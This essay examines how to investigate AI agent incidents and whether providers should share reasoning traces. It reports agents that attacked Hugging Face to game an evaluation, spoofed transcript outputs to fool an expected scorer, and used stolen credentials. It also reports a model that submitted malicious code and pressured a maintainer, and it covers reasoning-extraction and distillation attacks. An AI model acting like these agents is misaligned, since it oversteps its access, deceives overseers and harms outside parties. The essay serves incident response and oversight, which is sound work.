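Hugging Face concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. Their actions fitted this well, since the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. OpenAI (2026) described the same goal when it first disclosed its part in the incident.

The traces suggest that the agents were instead searching Hugging Face largely for clues about how their answers would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the secret strings, so they already had answers to submit. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by the wrong route. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have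 submitted its computed string and passed. Much of the attack therefore resulted from a mistaken belief, which investigators could not have discovered from a log of actions.

The evidence for this account has limits too. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' runs. It judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and an agent could want the record of another run either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. OpenAI's August report, written with access to the traces, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

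Hugging Face was therefore right that the agents were trying to cheat, but probably wrong about what most of them were after. A company that thinks the agents were looking for the answers will lock the answers away. If the agents were trying to fool a scorer, the company also needs to remove the impossible tasks and find out whether agents tampered with their transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents recognized that they were doing something unintended, and the agents often wrote that they were. One noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Without the transcripts, the actions could also be read more innocently. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying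 to break things".

### How a trace can mislead

A trace contains the model's account of events, which may be wrong even about the model's own role. One agent started the main message board, and the others copied the idea after finding its messages. That agent later reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. An investigator who had only its trace might conclude that it had joined the group, when it had largely brought the group together.

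The actions in a transcript can also be false. Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such substitutions. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones.

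OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But the investigators reported altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the two reports refer to different logs. An investigator can avoid relying on either account by comparing the transcript with an operating-system log kept on another machine.

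Traces can also be too long for people to read in full. Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had labelled the change as diagnostics, but the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

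### Three shorter cases

In July, Claude Mythos 5 carried out a supply-chain attack during an AISI test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model often gave the excuse that its targets were simulated, which would make the attack look like a misunderstanding. AISI could test this explanation because it operated the test and could replay the situation. If the belief had driven the attack, correcting it should have made attacks rarer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which AISI published in October, reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

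Wijk and colleagues could not run this kind of experiment on the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read the reasons its agents gave for attacking, but could not change one of the agents' beliefs and see whether they still attacked.

In another July incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police received the tip, but it went to spam. Anthropic had the agent's records and disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police could not have been expected to recognise a message in spam as part of an AI evaluation. An agent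 identifier and a contact address in the tip would have given them someone to contact.

Outside researchers traced attacks on RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software packages, to OpenAI agents. Such researchers can examine what an attacker leaves in public, such as packages and accounts, but they can't read the prompts or the reasoning. They may be able to establish where an attack came from and still need the provider to explain why it happened.

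Outside researchers also have to be careful about what counts as a match. OpenAI's technical report mentions a Ruby package that agents used on 13 July to attack the company's own package server. This doesn't show that the same agents attacked the public registry, because a shared programming language is weak evidence. The credentials and storage account in the Hugging Face case are stronger evidence because they are very unlikely to have matched by chance.

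### Investigating the settings edit

Suppose the shop has just discovered that the login limit is 500. The team should restore the limit and revoke the agent's access, then preserve the evidence by suspending automatic deletion and copying the records to storage that the agent's account can't reach. These records include the full requests, the unprocessed responses, the encrypted reasoning blocks, and the logs from the gateway, operating system, and login service.

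Investigators should copy records early. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the systems that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the entries, but can't rule it out.

Every record also needs a timestamp. OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could easily lead a team to confuse cause and effect.

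Next, the team records the model version and the run's settings, including the standing prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort and any safeguards that were switched off. The settings can matter as much as the model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing prompt and scaffold from its coding product. If the team wants to replay the run, it should do so before the provider stops serving that model version.

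The written account should begin with only what the agent did, for example that it changed the limit from 5 to 500 at 14:32, as both the file log and the gateway log show. A separate list should give the possible reasons, such as a shortcut, a misread ticket or an attacker's instruction, with the evidence for and against each. The team can search everything the agent read for a planted instruction. It can also replay the task in an isolated copy of the system, changing one thing at a time, such as using a ticket that explicitly forbids changes to login settings. If the agent still raises the limit, a misread ticket becomes a less likely explanation.

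The provider should hear from the shop on the first day. The provider or reseller may be about to delete its copy of the run, if it kept one. The questions should give request identifiers and exact times, since a general enquiry may get a general answer:

- Do you still hold the prompts, outputs or reasoning for these requests? When will you delete them, and will you keep them until we finish?
- Does the reasoning before the 14:32 tool call mention the account lockout, the login limit or permission to change it? Please quote the passage.
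- Will you decrypt the attached reasoning blocks?
- Which model version, summariser and hidden instructions did you use for these requests?
- Did any of your classifiers flag them, and have other customers reported similar edits?

The provider has an interest in the outcome of the investigation, so when it explains why the agent acted as it did, the shop should ask for the relevant passage of the agent's reasoning as well as the provider's conclusion.

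A team that plans to use a language model to read the logs should choose the model before an incident. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them access without its cybersecurity classifiers.

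### Reporting what could not be examined

The final report should estimate how much of the evidence the investigators saw. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified tool calls until OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search.

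To test the larger set, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93, and for another six they found the agent but not the action. Allowing for gaps in the transcripts, they estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The shop can do much the same by choosing 50 file changes from the operating-system log and looking for the tool call behind each. If it can't find the tool call for ten of the changes, its account of the agent's actions has a serious gap.

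Wijk and colleagues also list what they did not investigate, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They disclose that OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Those logs will be much more useful if they also record what was not investigated and what was withheld.

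The shop's own report can be short, though a law or contract may require more. It might state that the agent raised the limit, that two independent logs recorded the change, and that nobody used the extra login attempts before the team restored the old value. It might add that the reason remains unknown because the shop had not requested reasoning summaries and the provider had deleted its copy of the trace. In three of five replays, the agent made the same edit after the tests failed, so a shortcut is the most likely explanation, but the replays used a newer version of the model.

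## Judging the reasons for withholding reasoning

The shop has asked its provider to quote the reasoning that came before the 14:32 tool call, and the provider may well refuse. Providers have good reasons not to publish reasoning traces, but not all of those reasons apply to sharing a trace with the security team of the company whose agent produced it.

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it explained in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, that it had decided to hide the model's reasoning from users after weighing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring that reasoning. Misuse and privacy have since become part of the argument.

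### What a competitor gains from full traces

In distillation, a student model trains on text from a teacher model. A reasoning trace gives the student the teacher's steps, checks and abandoned attempts as well as the final answer, so a competitor with enough traces could avoid repeating much of the research and computing that went into the teacher.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured the difference between training a student model on a teacher's exact reasoning traces and training it on summaries. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, describes two students made from the same starting model. One trained on the teacher's exact traces and the other on the summaries that customers see. The teacher, a model of Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Both students then had a little reinforcement learning, in which a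 model earns rewards for correct answers. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro, another test of security skills. Anthropic made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

The OpenAI figures below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives the Anthropic ones.

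| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, with little room to reason | 18.0% | 13.6% |
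| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |

In the first four rows, the students could use up to about 520,000 weighted tokens of reasoning. At that limit, training on full traces added 8 to 10 percentage points after reinforcement learning. With only about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better, possibly because the student trained on full traces had learned to write long traces and reached the limit. Full traces therefore mainly help a competitor that can afford to let its model reason at length.

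Neither news report gives the student's score without any distillation, which is needed to judge how much hiding the traces helps. If the same reinforcement learning alone had brought the student to 20% on ExploitBench, hiding the traces would remove about 60% of what a copier would gain from distillation (9.8 of 16 points). If it had brought the student only to 5%, hiding them would remove about a third.

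Both companies want to justify withholding, which is a reason to wait for outside replications. But Anthropic evidently takes the threat seriously, since it says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic came to trillions of tokens.

The companies present this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading US models. OpenAI's experiment makes the worry more concrete, because the students became better at exploiting software even though the teacher did only authorised, defensive work.

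### Attempts to extract the hidden reasoning

Some copiers go to a lot of trouble to get reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation in July to extract protected reasoning. OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious requests from about 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. These requests were attempts, and not necessarily successful. By 28 July, when the company says it stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations.

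OpenAI attributes a core group of these accounts to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution and would not share more. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) covered another flaw, reported by Xint, that let researchers move OpenAI's reasoning traces between models.

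OpenAI has since strengthened its protections. It trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to check the customer's input, the answer and the values that the model passes to tools. OpenAI ran tests with six attacking models that could adapt their tactics but had access only to what a customer sees. Their attempts to extract reasoning about earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

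That is a large improvement, although OpenAI did the measuring and the comparison is between different models as well as different protections. At 0.2%, a million attempts would still produce about 2,000 successes, so the outcome also depends heavily on how soon OpenAI bans the accounts involved. It bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic reports early evidence that its own measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

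### How much hiding traces slows copying

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Their advisory called the practice the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said the companies had used millions of requests to collect billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies stressed that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

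It is much harder to establish how far distillation explains the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the strongest case that it matters. It cites an estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in 16 million exchanges. The dataset of example solutions behind DeepSeek's R1 had only about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that companies this competitive would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if the effort weren't working.

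But CNAS also concedes that nobody can cleanly attribute the gap to distillation. Chinese models come closest to US ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. Either distillation or a decision to spend limited resources on economically useful skills could produce this pattern. Just Security quotes a more modest claim by Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, that distillation is "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress. Talent, energy and data, which CNAS counts among China's strengths, presumably explain some of the rest.

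The share that came from full traces is smaller still. Claude 4 models have returned only summaries since May 2025, so many of those 16 million exchanges probably contained no raw reasoning. Of the four ways CNAS describes to use a stronger model in training another, only extracting reasoning requires the trace. The others are generating training data, cleaning data and grading the student model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also describes methods that don't require the trace, such as collecting good answers or using Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

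Models can learn even reasoning ability from another model's answers. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* trained models to write plausible traces from a target model's questions and answers, with or without its summaries. Students trained on these synthetic traces improved substantially and did better than students trained directly on other models' answers and summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) used a weak model to reconstruct traces from summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions improved about as much as students trained on the original traces.

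OpenAI's students, by contrast, still did much better with exact traces after reinforcement learning. The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI trained one student directly on the summaries, without reconstructing the traces. Javaheri and colleagues compared originals with reconstructions on mathematics problems, using a very small student with three billion parameters. A summary of a long security investigation leaves much more to guess than the main steps of a mathematics solution. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) found an intermediate result in *Compress-Distill*. Students trained on compressed traces kept up to 96% of the accuracy that full traces gave, but full traces did best at every model size.

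Hiding traces therefore probably makes copying slower and more expensive, especially for long agent tasks, without preventing it. Providers could protect themselves further by also leaving steps out of the answers, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, just as someone copying the model does.

### Dangerous content that the answer leaves out

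A model asked for a working attack on a particular program might work out how the attack would go, conclude that the request is dangerous and refuse. Publishing its reasoning would then reveal the attack, even though the refusal itself is safe to publish. Panfilov and colleagues found such cases, in which the hidden reasoning contained hazardous information and the visible answer safely declined. They attribute this to models' tendency to keep harmful content out of the answer instead of avoiding it in their reasoning.

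This argument has become stronger as models have improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of hacking ability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Anyone who could read such a model's reasoning on refused requests could get around many of its refusals.

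However, only some passages of the reasoning are dangerous. Anthropic's API already has a separate type of block for reasoning that the company encrypts for safety, so a provider could withhold the dangerous passages and return the rest. Its filter would miss some dangerous text and remove some harmless text. It should need to remove very little from the reasoning of an agent that repairs date comparisons.

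Filtering out dangerous passages doesn't address the risk shown in OpenAI's experiment, because traces of permitted work can teach a student model offensive skills even when no single passage is dangerous. But a student model needs many traces to learn this way, and a company that reads its own agent's traces for signs of trouble isn't using them to train one.

Withholding dangerous passages also makes monitoring harder. If an attacker's planted instruction led the shop's agent to plan a break-in, the filter might remove the passage the security team most needed. The provider could at least report that it had withheld a passage, at which step, and whether the subject was hacking or something else. That would give the team enough reason to stop the agent and look at its actions.

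### Whether readers would spoil the reasoning

Apart from any concern about competitors, some safety researchers favour hiding traces because customer complaints could affect how the model is trained. Traces can be rude, confused or alarming. If millions of customers read them, they will complain, and the provider will be tempted to train the model to write more presentable ones. That training could teach the model to leave its plans to misbehave out of the trace.

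OpenAI argued in its 2024 announcement that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way. A summary solves this problem because the provider can make the summary as polite as it likes without altering the reasoning.

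Hiding the trace from customers is not enough to protect it. OpenAI was already hiding reasoning from customers when it accidentally graded some of it in training, and Astra's traces became less revealing although customers never saw them. A provider protects the trace by not grading it in training, and it can keep or break that rule no matter who else reads the trace.

The argument also depends on who reads the reasoning. A person chatting with an assistant might object to its tone, but tone is irrelevant to a monitoring program, which the shop could run on the full trace while showing customers only the summary. OpenAI's monitors read the full reasoning in its internal deployments, and the company has extended its misalignment monitoring to every outside use of Astra that involves tools. If OpenAI can have a program read traces without degrading them, a deployer can too, as long as nobody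 uses the results in training.

Deployers' monitors could still give providers a commercial reason to make traces sound innocent, if enough deployers objected to false alarms. For example, an agent might often write "let me hack around this" before an ordinary repair, and the monitor might raise an alarm each time. The deployer may then complain to the provider or switch to a model whose traces set off fewer alarms. A provider could promise not to train on its traces or on customers' alarms, but customers couldn't check that it kept the promise.

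Publishing traces for everyone carries a further risk, because developers would end up training later models on them. OpenAI's November study found that training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its own trace, but nobody seems to have tested whether published traces would have this effect.

The argument is good against putting raw reasoning in front of the public, and weak against a deployer's monitor.

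### Passwords inside unreadable blocks

An agent's reasoning often repeats what the agent has read. The shop's login tests contain passwords, so its agent may well have copied one into its reasoning while working out why the account was locked. That is a reason to keep traces away from strangers, and the best evidence for it comes from traces that were supposed to be unreadable.

Developers often publish the logs of their agents' sessions, including the encrypted reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these blocks from public sources and recovered their contents by exploiting a flaw in the providers' systems. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from genuine user sessions. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and the attacks no longer work.

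In a later post, Panfilov and colleagues report that 64 of the items did not appear in the visible part of the session. (The post counts 704 items in genuine user sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's total of 549.) Some personal data was not in the user's input and apparently came from the model's stored memory. So a developer who removed every visible password before publishing could still have leaked one.

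This finding supports both sides. If the traces had been readable, anyone who found the logs could have taken the passwords without exploiting a flaw. But developers could also have seen the passwords and deleted them, and ordinary secret-scanning software would have caught many. The developers published the blocks because they didn't know what was inside. The flaw also let an attacker plant an instruction inside a block, where neither the user nor a monitor reading the visible conversation could find it. The post argues that this kind of attack exists only because providers hide the reasoning and then leave customers to store it.

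Privacy is a weak reason for the provider to withhold a trace from the deployer, since most of the personal data came from the deployer. It is, however, a reason for the deployer to handle the blocks carefully. The shop should remove them from any log it shares, treat any it has already published as a leak, and replace the passwords and keys that the agent could have read. It can keep private copies as evidence for investigations, under the same access controls as the passwords.

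### The case for giving deployers the trace

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what a complex agent did. He concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign of a process going wrong, and that seeing it can let someone stop an agent before it does something destructive.

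Payment alone is a weak argument for access to the reasoning. A client who pays a consultant by the hour has no automatic right to the consultant's notes. All four commercial providers in the shop's inventory withhold the trace, so a dissatisfied customer can only switch to an open-weight model, which is often some months behind. The stronger argument from payment is that only the provider counts the tokens, and the customer can't check the count without the text.

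The shop's responsibility to its customers is a better argument for disclosure. If the settings edit lets an attacker into customers' accounts, the shop has to explain it to them, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. It can explain and repair using its own logs, but to prevent a repeat it needs to know why the agent made the edit. The provider has the best evidence of this, but the shop suffers more if the provider doesn't examine it.

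A provider could reply that it already monitors the traces on the deployer's behalf, as OpenAI does for Astra, using what it calls significant compute. But the deployer can't configure that monitor, and the monitor lacks the deployer's information about what the agent was allowed to do.

Deployers also can't check a provider's assessment of its own model. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same document reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor flagged 80 of them, while Astra received 40 flags. Astra may have misbehaved in 50 runs, with the monitor catching 80%, or in 100 runs, with the monitor catching 40%. Someone with the reasoning traces and tool calls could investigate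 which is closer to the truth, but at present only OpenAI has them, and it has an interest in the answer.

Outside researchers have a similar complaint. Panfilov and colleagues write that when hidden reasoning briefly became readable, people could test old guesses about leading models against real traces, which safety research on these models otherwise largely lacks. Since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policies have explicitly forbidden attempts to extract protected reasoning, including on someone else's behalf, so an evaluator who tried to compare a summary with the trace behind it would break the rules.

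The protections make some legitimate monitoring harder. Many teams give their agents a logging tool with a field for the reason behind each action. OpenAI's classifiers now check tool arguments for leaked reasoning, and a candid entry in that field could conceivably trigger one, although the company trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. When an edit to an old tool result makes the API discard later reasoning, the model has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and may give a worse answer, as 日本時事新聞 notes.

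Anthropic says the false positive rate of its classifiers is below 0.1%. Since 24 September, it has charged for requests that the classifiers block. A deployer making 100,000 requests a month could pay for up to 100 that were wrongly blocked. OpenAI's November document doesn't give a false positive rate.

The case for disclosure rests partly on experiments with models such as GPT-5, which wrote down most of their plans. The case is weaker for models that write down fewer, because deployers lose less by not seeing their traces. Those traces may still be almost as useful to competitors, since a trace can omit a bad intention and still contain an excellent worked solution. Over time, this could make withholding easier to justify, at least for models whose traces reveal little about their intentions.

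### Altering traces so that they teach badly

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by releasing traces that people can read but student models learn little from. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the model picks each token. Normally the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is its logit. In simplified form, the method makes it proportional to exp(zᵢ + λdᵢ), where dᵢ estimates how much worse a student would become by training on that token, and λ sets how strongly the method favours tokens that harm the student.

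In the earlier example, the agent had to choose among three file names with logits of 2, 1 and 0. If naming file B would harm a student and the method adds 1.5 to B's logit, the probability of B rises from 24% to 59%, and that of A falls from 67% to 36%. The model will now usually name the file it would otherwise have ranked second and continue its reasoning from there.

Altering the traces also makes the teacher worse. Javaheri and colleagues tested settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and they think even 10% is probably too much for a commercial product. Students trained on the altered traces at first did worse than a student trained on unaltered ones, but after reinforcement learning, those in the two milder settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so the copier still gained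 from the altered traces. Only the harshest setting did lasting damage to the students, mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

How useful the trace is to a monitor depends on when the provider alters it. If the provider alters the tokens while the model is reasoning, the trace still records the text the model acted on. The monitor can use it, but the agent makes more mistakes and its wording becomes stranger, which would probably raise the false alarm rate. If the provider lets the model reason normally and alters only the copy it sends, the agent works as well as before, but the copy is no longer a record of the run, and an investigator might quote a line from it that the model never wrote.

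A copier who can recognise altered traces can throw them away, so the designers of these methods have a reason to make the changes hard to spot. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes detectability into account. But if a copier can't detect a change, neither can an overseer. A summary is at least labelled, so the shop knows to treat it as a second-hand account. A provider that altered its traces would need to disclose this, say whether it alters them before or after the model uses them, and give investigators the originals.

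Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences which look at many requests together may work better than changes to individual traces. Anthropic similarly observes that a distiller can be recognised by a pattern of near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A deployer's traffic looks different, so this kind of defence needn't damage the deployer's evidence. It works less well when requests go through a cloud reseller, because the developer may never see them.

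### From whom each reason justifies withholding

| Reason | The public and unknown accounts | A known deployer's monitor | An outside evaluator or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces help competitors | Justifies withholding | Justifies limits on volume and reuse | Only if the evaluator also works for a competitor |
| Traces contain dangerous material | Justifies withholding | Justifies withholding particular passages | Only if the reader can't store it safely |
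| Readers create pressure to tidy traces | Justifies withholding | Weak, if the provider doesn't train on traces or alarms | Very weak |
| Traces contain private data | Justifies withholding | Hardly applies to the deployer's own data | The deployer should have to agree, unless the law requires disclosure |

Competition justifies the most withholding, because a provider can't easily tell customers who deploy its model from those who distill it, meaning they train a copy on its outputs. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If every business account could switch on full traces, distillers would open business accounts. Honest deployers would also leak some traces, as happened with the published session logs. So a provider is entitled to ask who a customer is and what it will do with the traces, and to refuse customers it can't identify.

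The provider could then probably be fairly generous in sharing reasoning, given the volumes involved. If the shop's agent writes 20,000 reasoning tokens per task and completes 1,000 tasks a month, it would need almost 27 years to produce as many tokens as the 6.4 billion behind DeepSeek's R1. A smaller, well-chosen collection could still be valuable, and the combined traces of many deployers would be very valuable, so the provider might reasonably require the shop's monitor to read the traces without keeping them all, or to read them on the provider's own servers.

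These reasons give the provider little reason to refuse the shop's request. The shop wants to read a few thousand tokens from one run, about its own login settings, after an incident it has to answer for. No competitor could train a useful model on so little text, the public wouldn't see it, and any passwords in it are the shop's own.

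## What the law requires providers to tell deployers

The AI laws of the European Union and the US states don't name the reasoning trace as something a deployer can demand, so the provider doesn't have to give it to the shop, though it may have little reason to refuse a few thousand tokens. A deployer would also like to know when the model changes, how it tends to fail, what the provider's monitors have flagged, how the model did in tests and what went wrong for other customers. The table shows what the main laws require providers to disclose on each point, to whom and when.

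| What a deployer wants | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Not mentioned, though a supply agreement for a high-risk system could cover them (from December 2027) | Nothing |
| Model changes | Changes planned in advance, to deployers of high-risk systems (from December 2027); current model documentation, to companies that build on the model (now) | A public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model (California, now) |
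| Known failures | To deployers of high-risk systems and to companies that turn a system into one (from December 2027) | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (California, now) |
| The provider's own alerts | Nothing, unless they lead to the correction of a high-risk system | Nothing |
| Test results | Accuracy figures, to deployers of high-risk systems (from December 2027); safety evaluations, to the EU's AI Office (now) | Public summaries (California, now) |
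| Incident records | To the authorities | To the state |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties towards deployers concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications can therefore rely on these duties, but an online shop that uses it to fix login code can't, because that isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

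Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system is the company that develops the finished system and puts it into service under its own name, even if the model comes from another company. Below, "system provider" means that company, and "provider" alone still means the model provider.

Article 13 requires the system provider to give deployers instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must include the accuracy the deployer can expect, known circumstances that could reduce it or endanger people's rights, and how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also list changes to the system, but only those the system provider had planned when it first assessed the system's conformity with the Act, so an unplanned update to the underlying model isn't covered.

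The wording of Article 13 favours a provider that withholds the reasoning trace. A deployer might argue that it is entitled to the trace because the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider could argue that a summary or a list of the main factors is enough, because the article requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". The article also requires a description of the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems may have little such ability.

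Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The logging duty covers only logs "under their control" (European Commission, *Article 26*), so a deployer doesn't break the law by lacking a trace that stayed on the provider's servers. When the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the system provider immediately, and then the authorities. The article doesn't require anyone to pass that report on to other deployers of the same agent. They would hear of it under Article 20 if the system provider concluded that the system broke the Act's rules and needed correcting.

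### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25 comes closest to giving a company access to evidence the model supplier holds. Article 25(4) requires a system provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, "technical access and other assistance" the system provider needs to comply with the Act. If a bank can't meet a duty without knowing why its agent refused an applicant, it can argue that the agreement must cover the agent's reasoning. But the paragraph bases this help on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the model supplier can point out that none of its main competitors hands over reasoning traces either.

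The second paragraph applies when a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to judge loan applicants. The original supplier must then provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, spelled out these duties. It also kept an exemption for suppliers that have clearly specified that customers must not turn their system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the terms of use could be enough to qualify.

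The same amendments made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They also postponed Articles 13, 25 and 26, which now apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as such a change. If it does, a provider's update could bring a bank's agent under the Act without the bank noticing.

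Trade secrets limit what a company can obtain. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, shows that Article 25 expressly protects them when a company takes over as system provider. The article doesn't expressly protect them in written supply agreements, but a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction says that suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets there either. A provider would probably claim that its traces are trade secrets, and the distillation experiments support that claim by showing that competitors could profit from them. Even so, protecting a trade secret doesn't always require withholding it, since companies routinely disclose trade secrets to customers who promise confidentiality.

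### What a company can ask for now

If the shop operates in the EU, Article 53 of the Act already helps it. The article requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build systems on it enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, whether or not those systems are high-risk. The 2026 amendments did not change this article, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

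Annex XII sets out the minimum contents: the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and information about the training data. Most of this would help a developer connect the model to other software but would not help a security team judge its behaviour. Evaluation results go in separate documents for the authorities.

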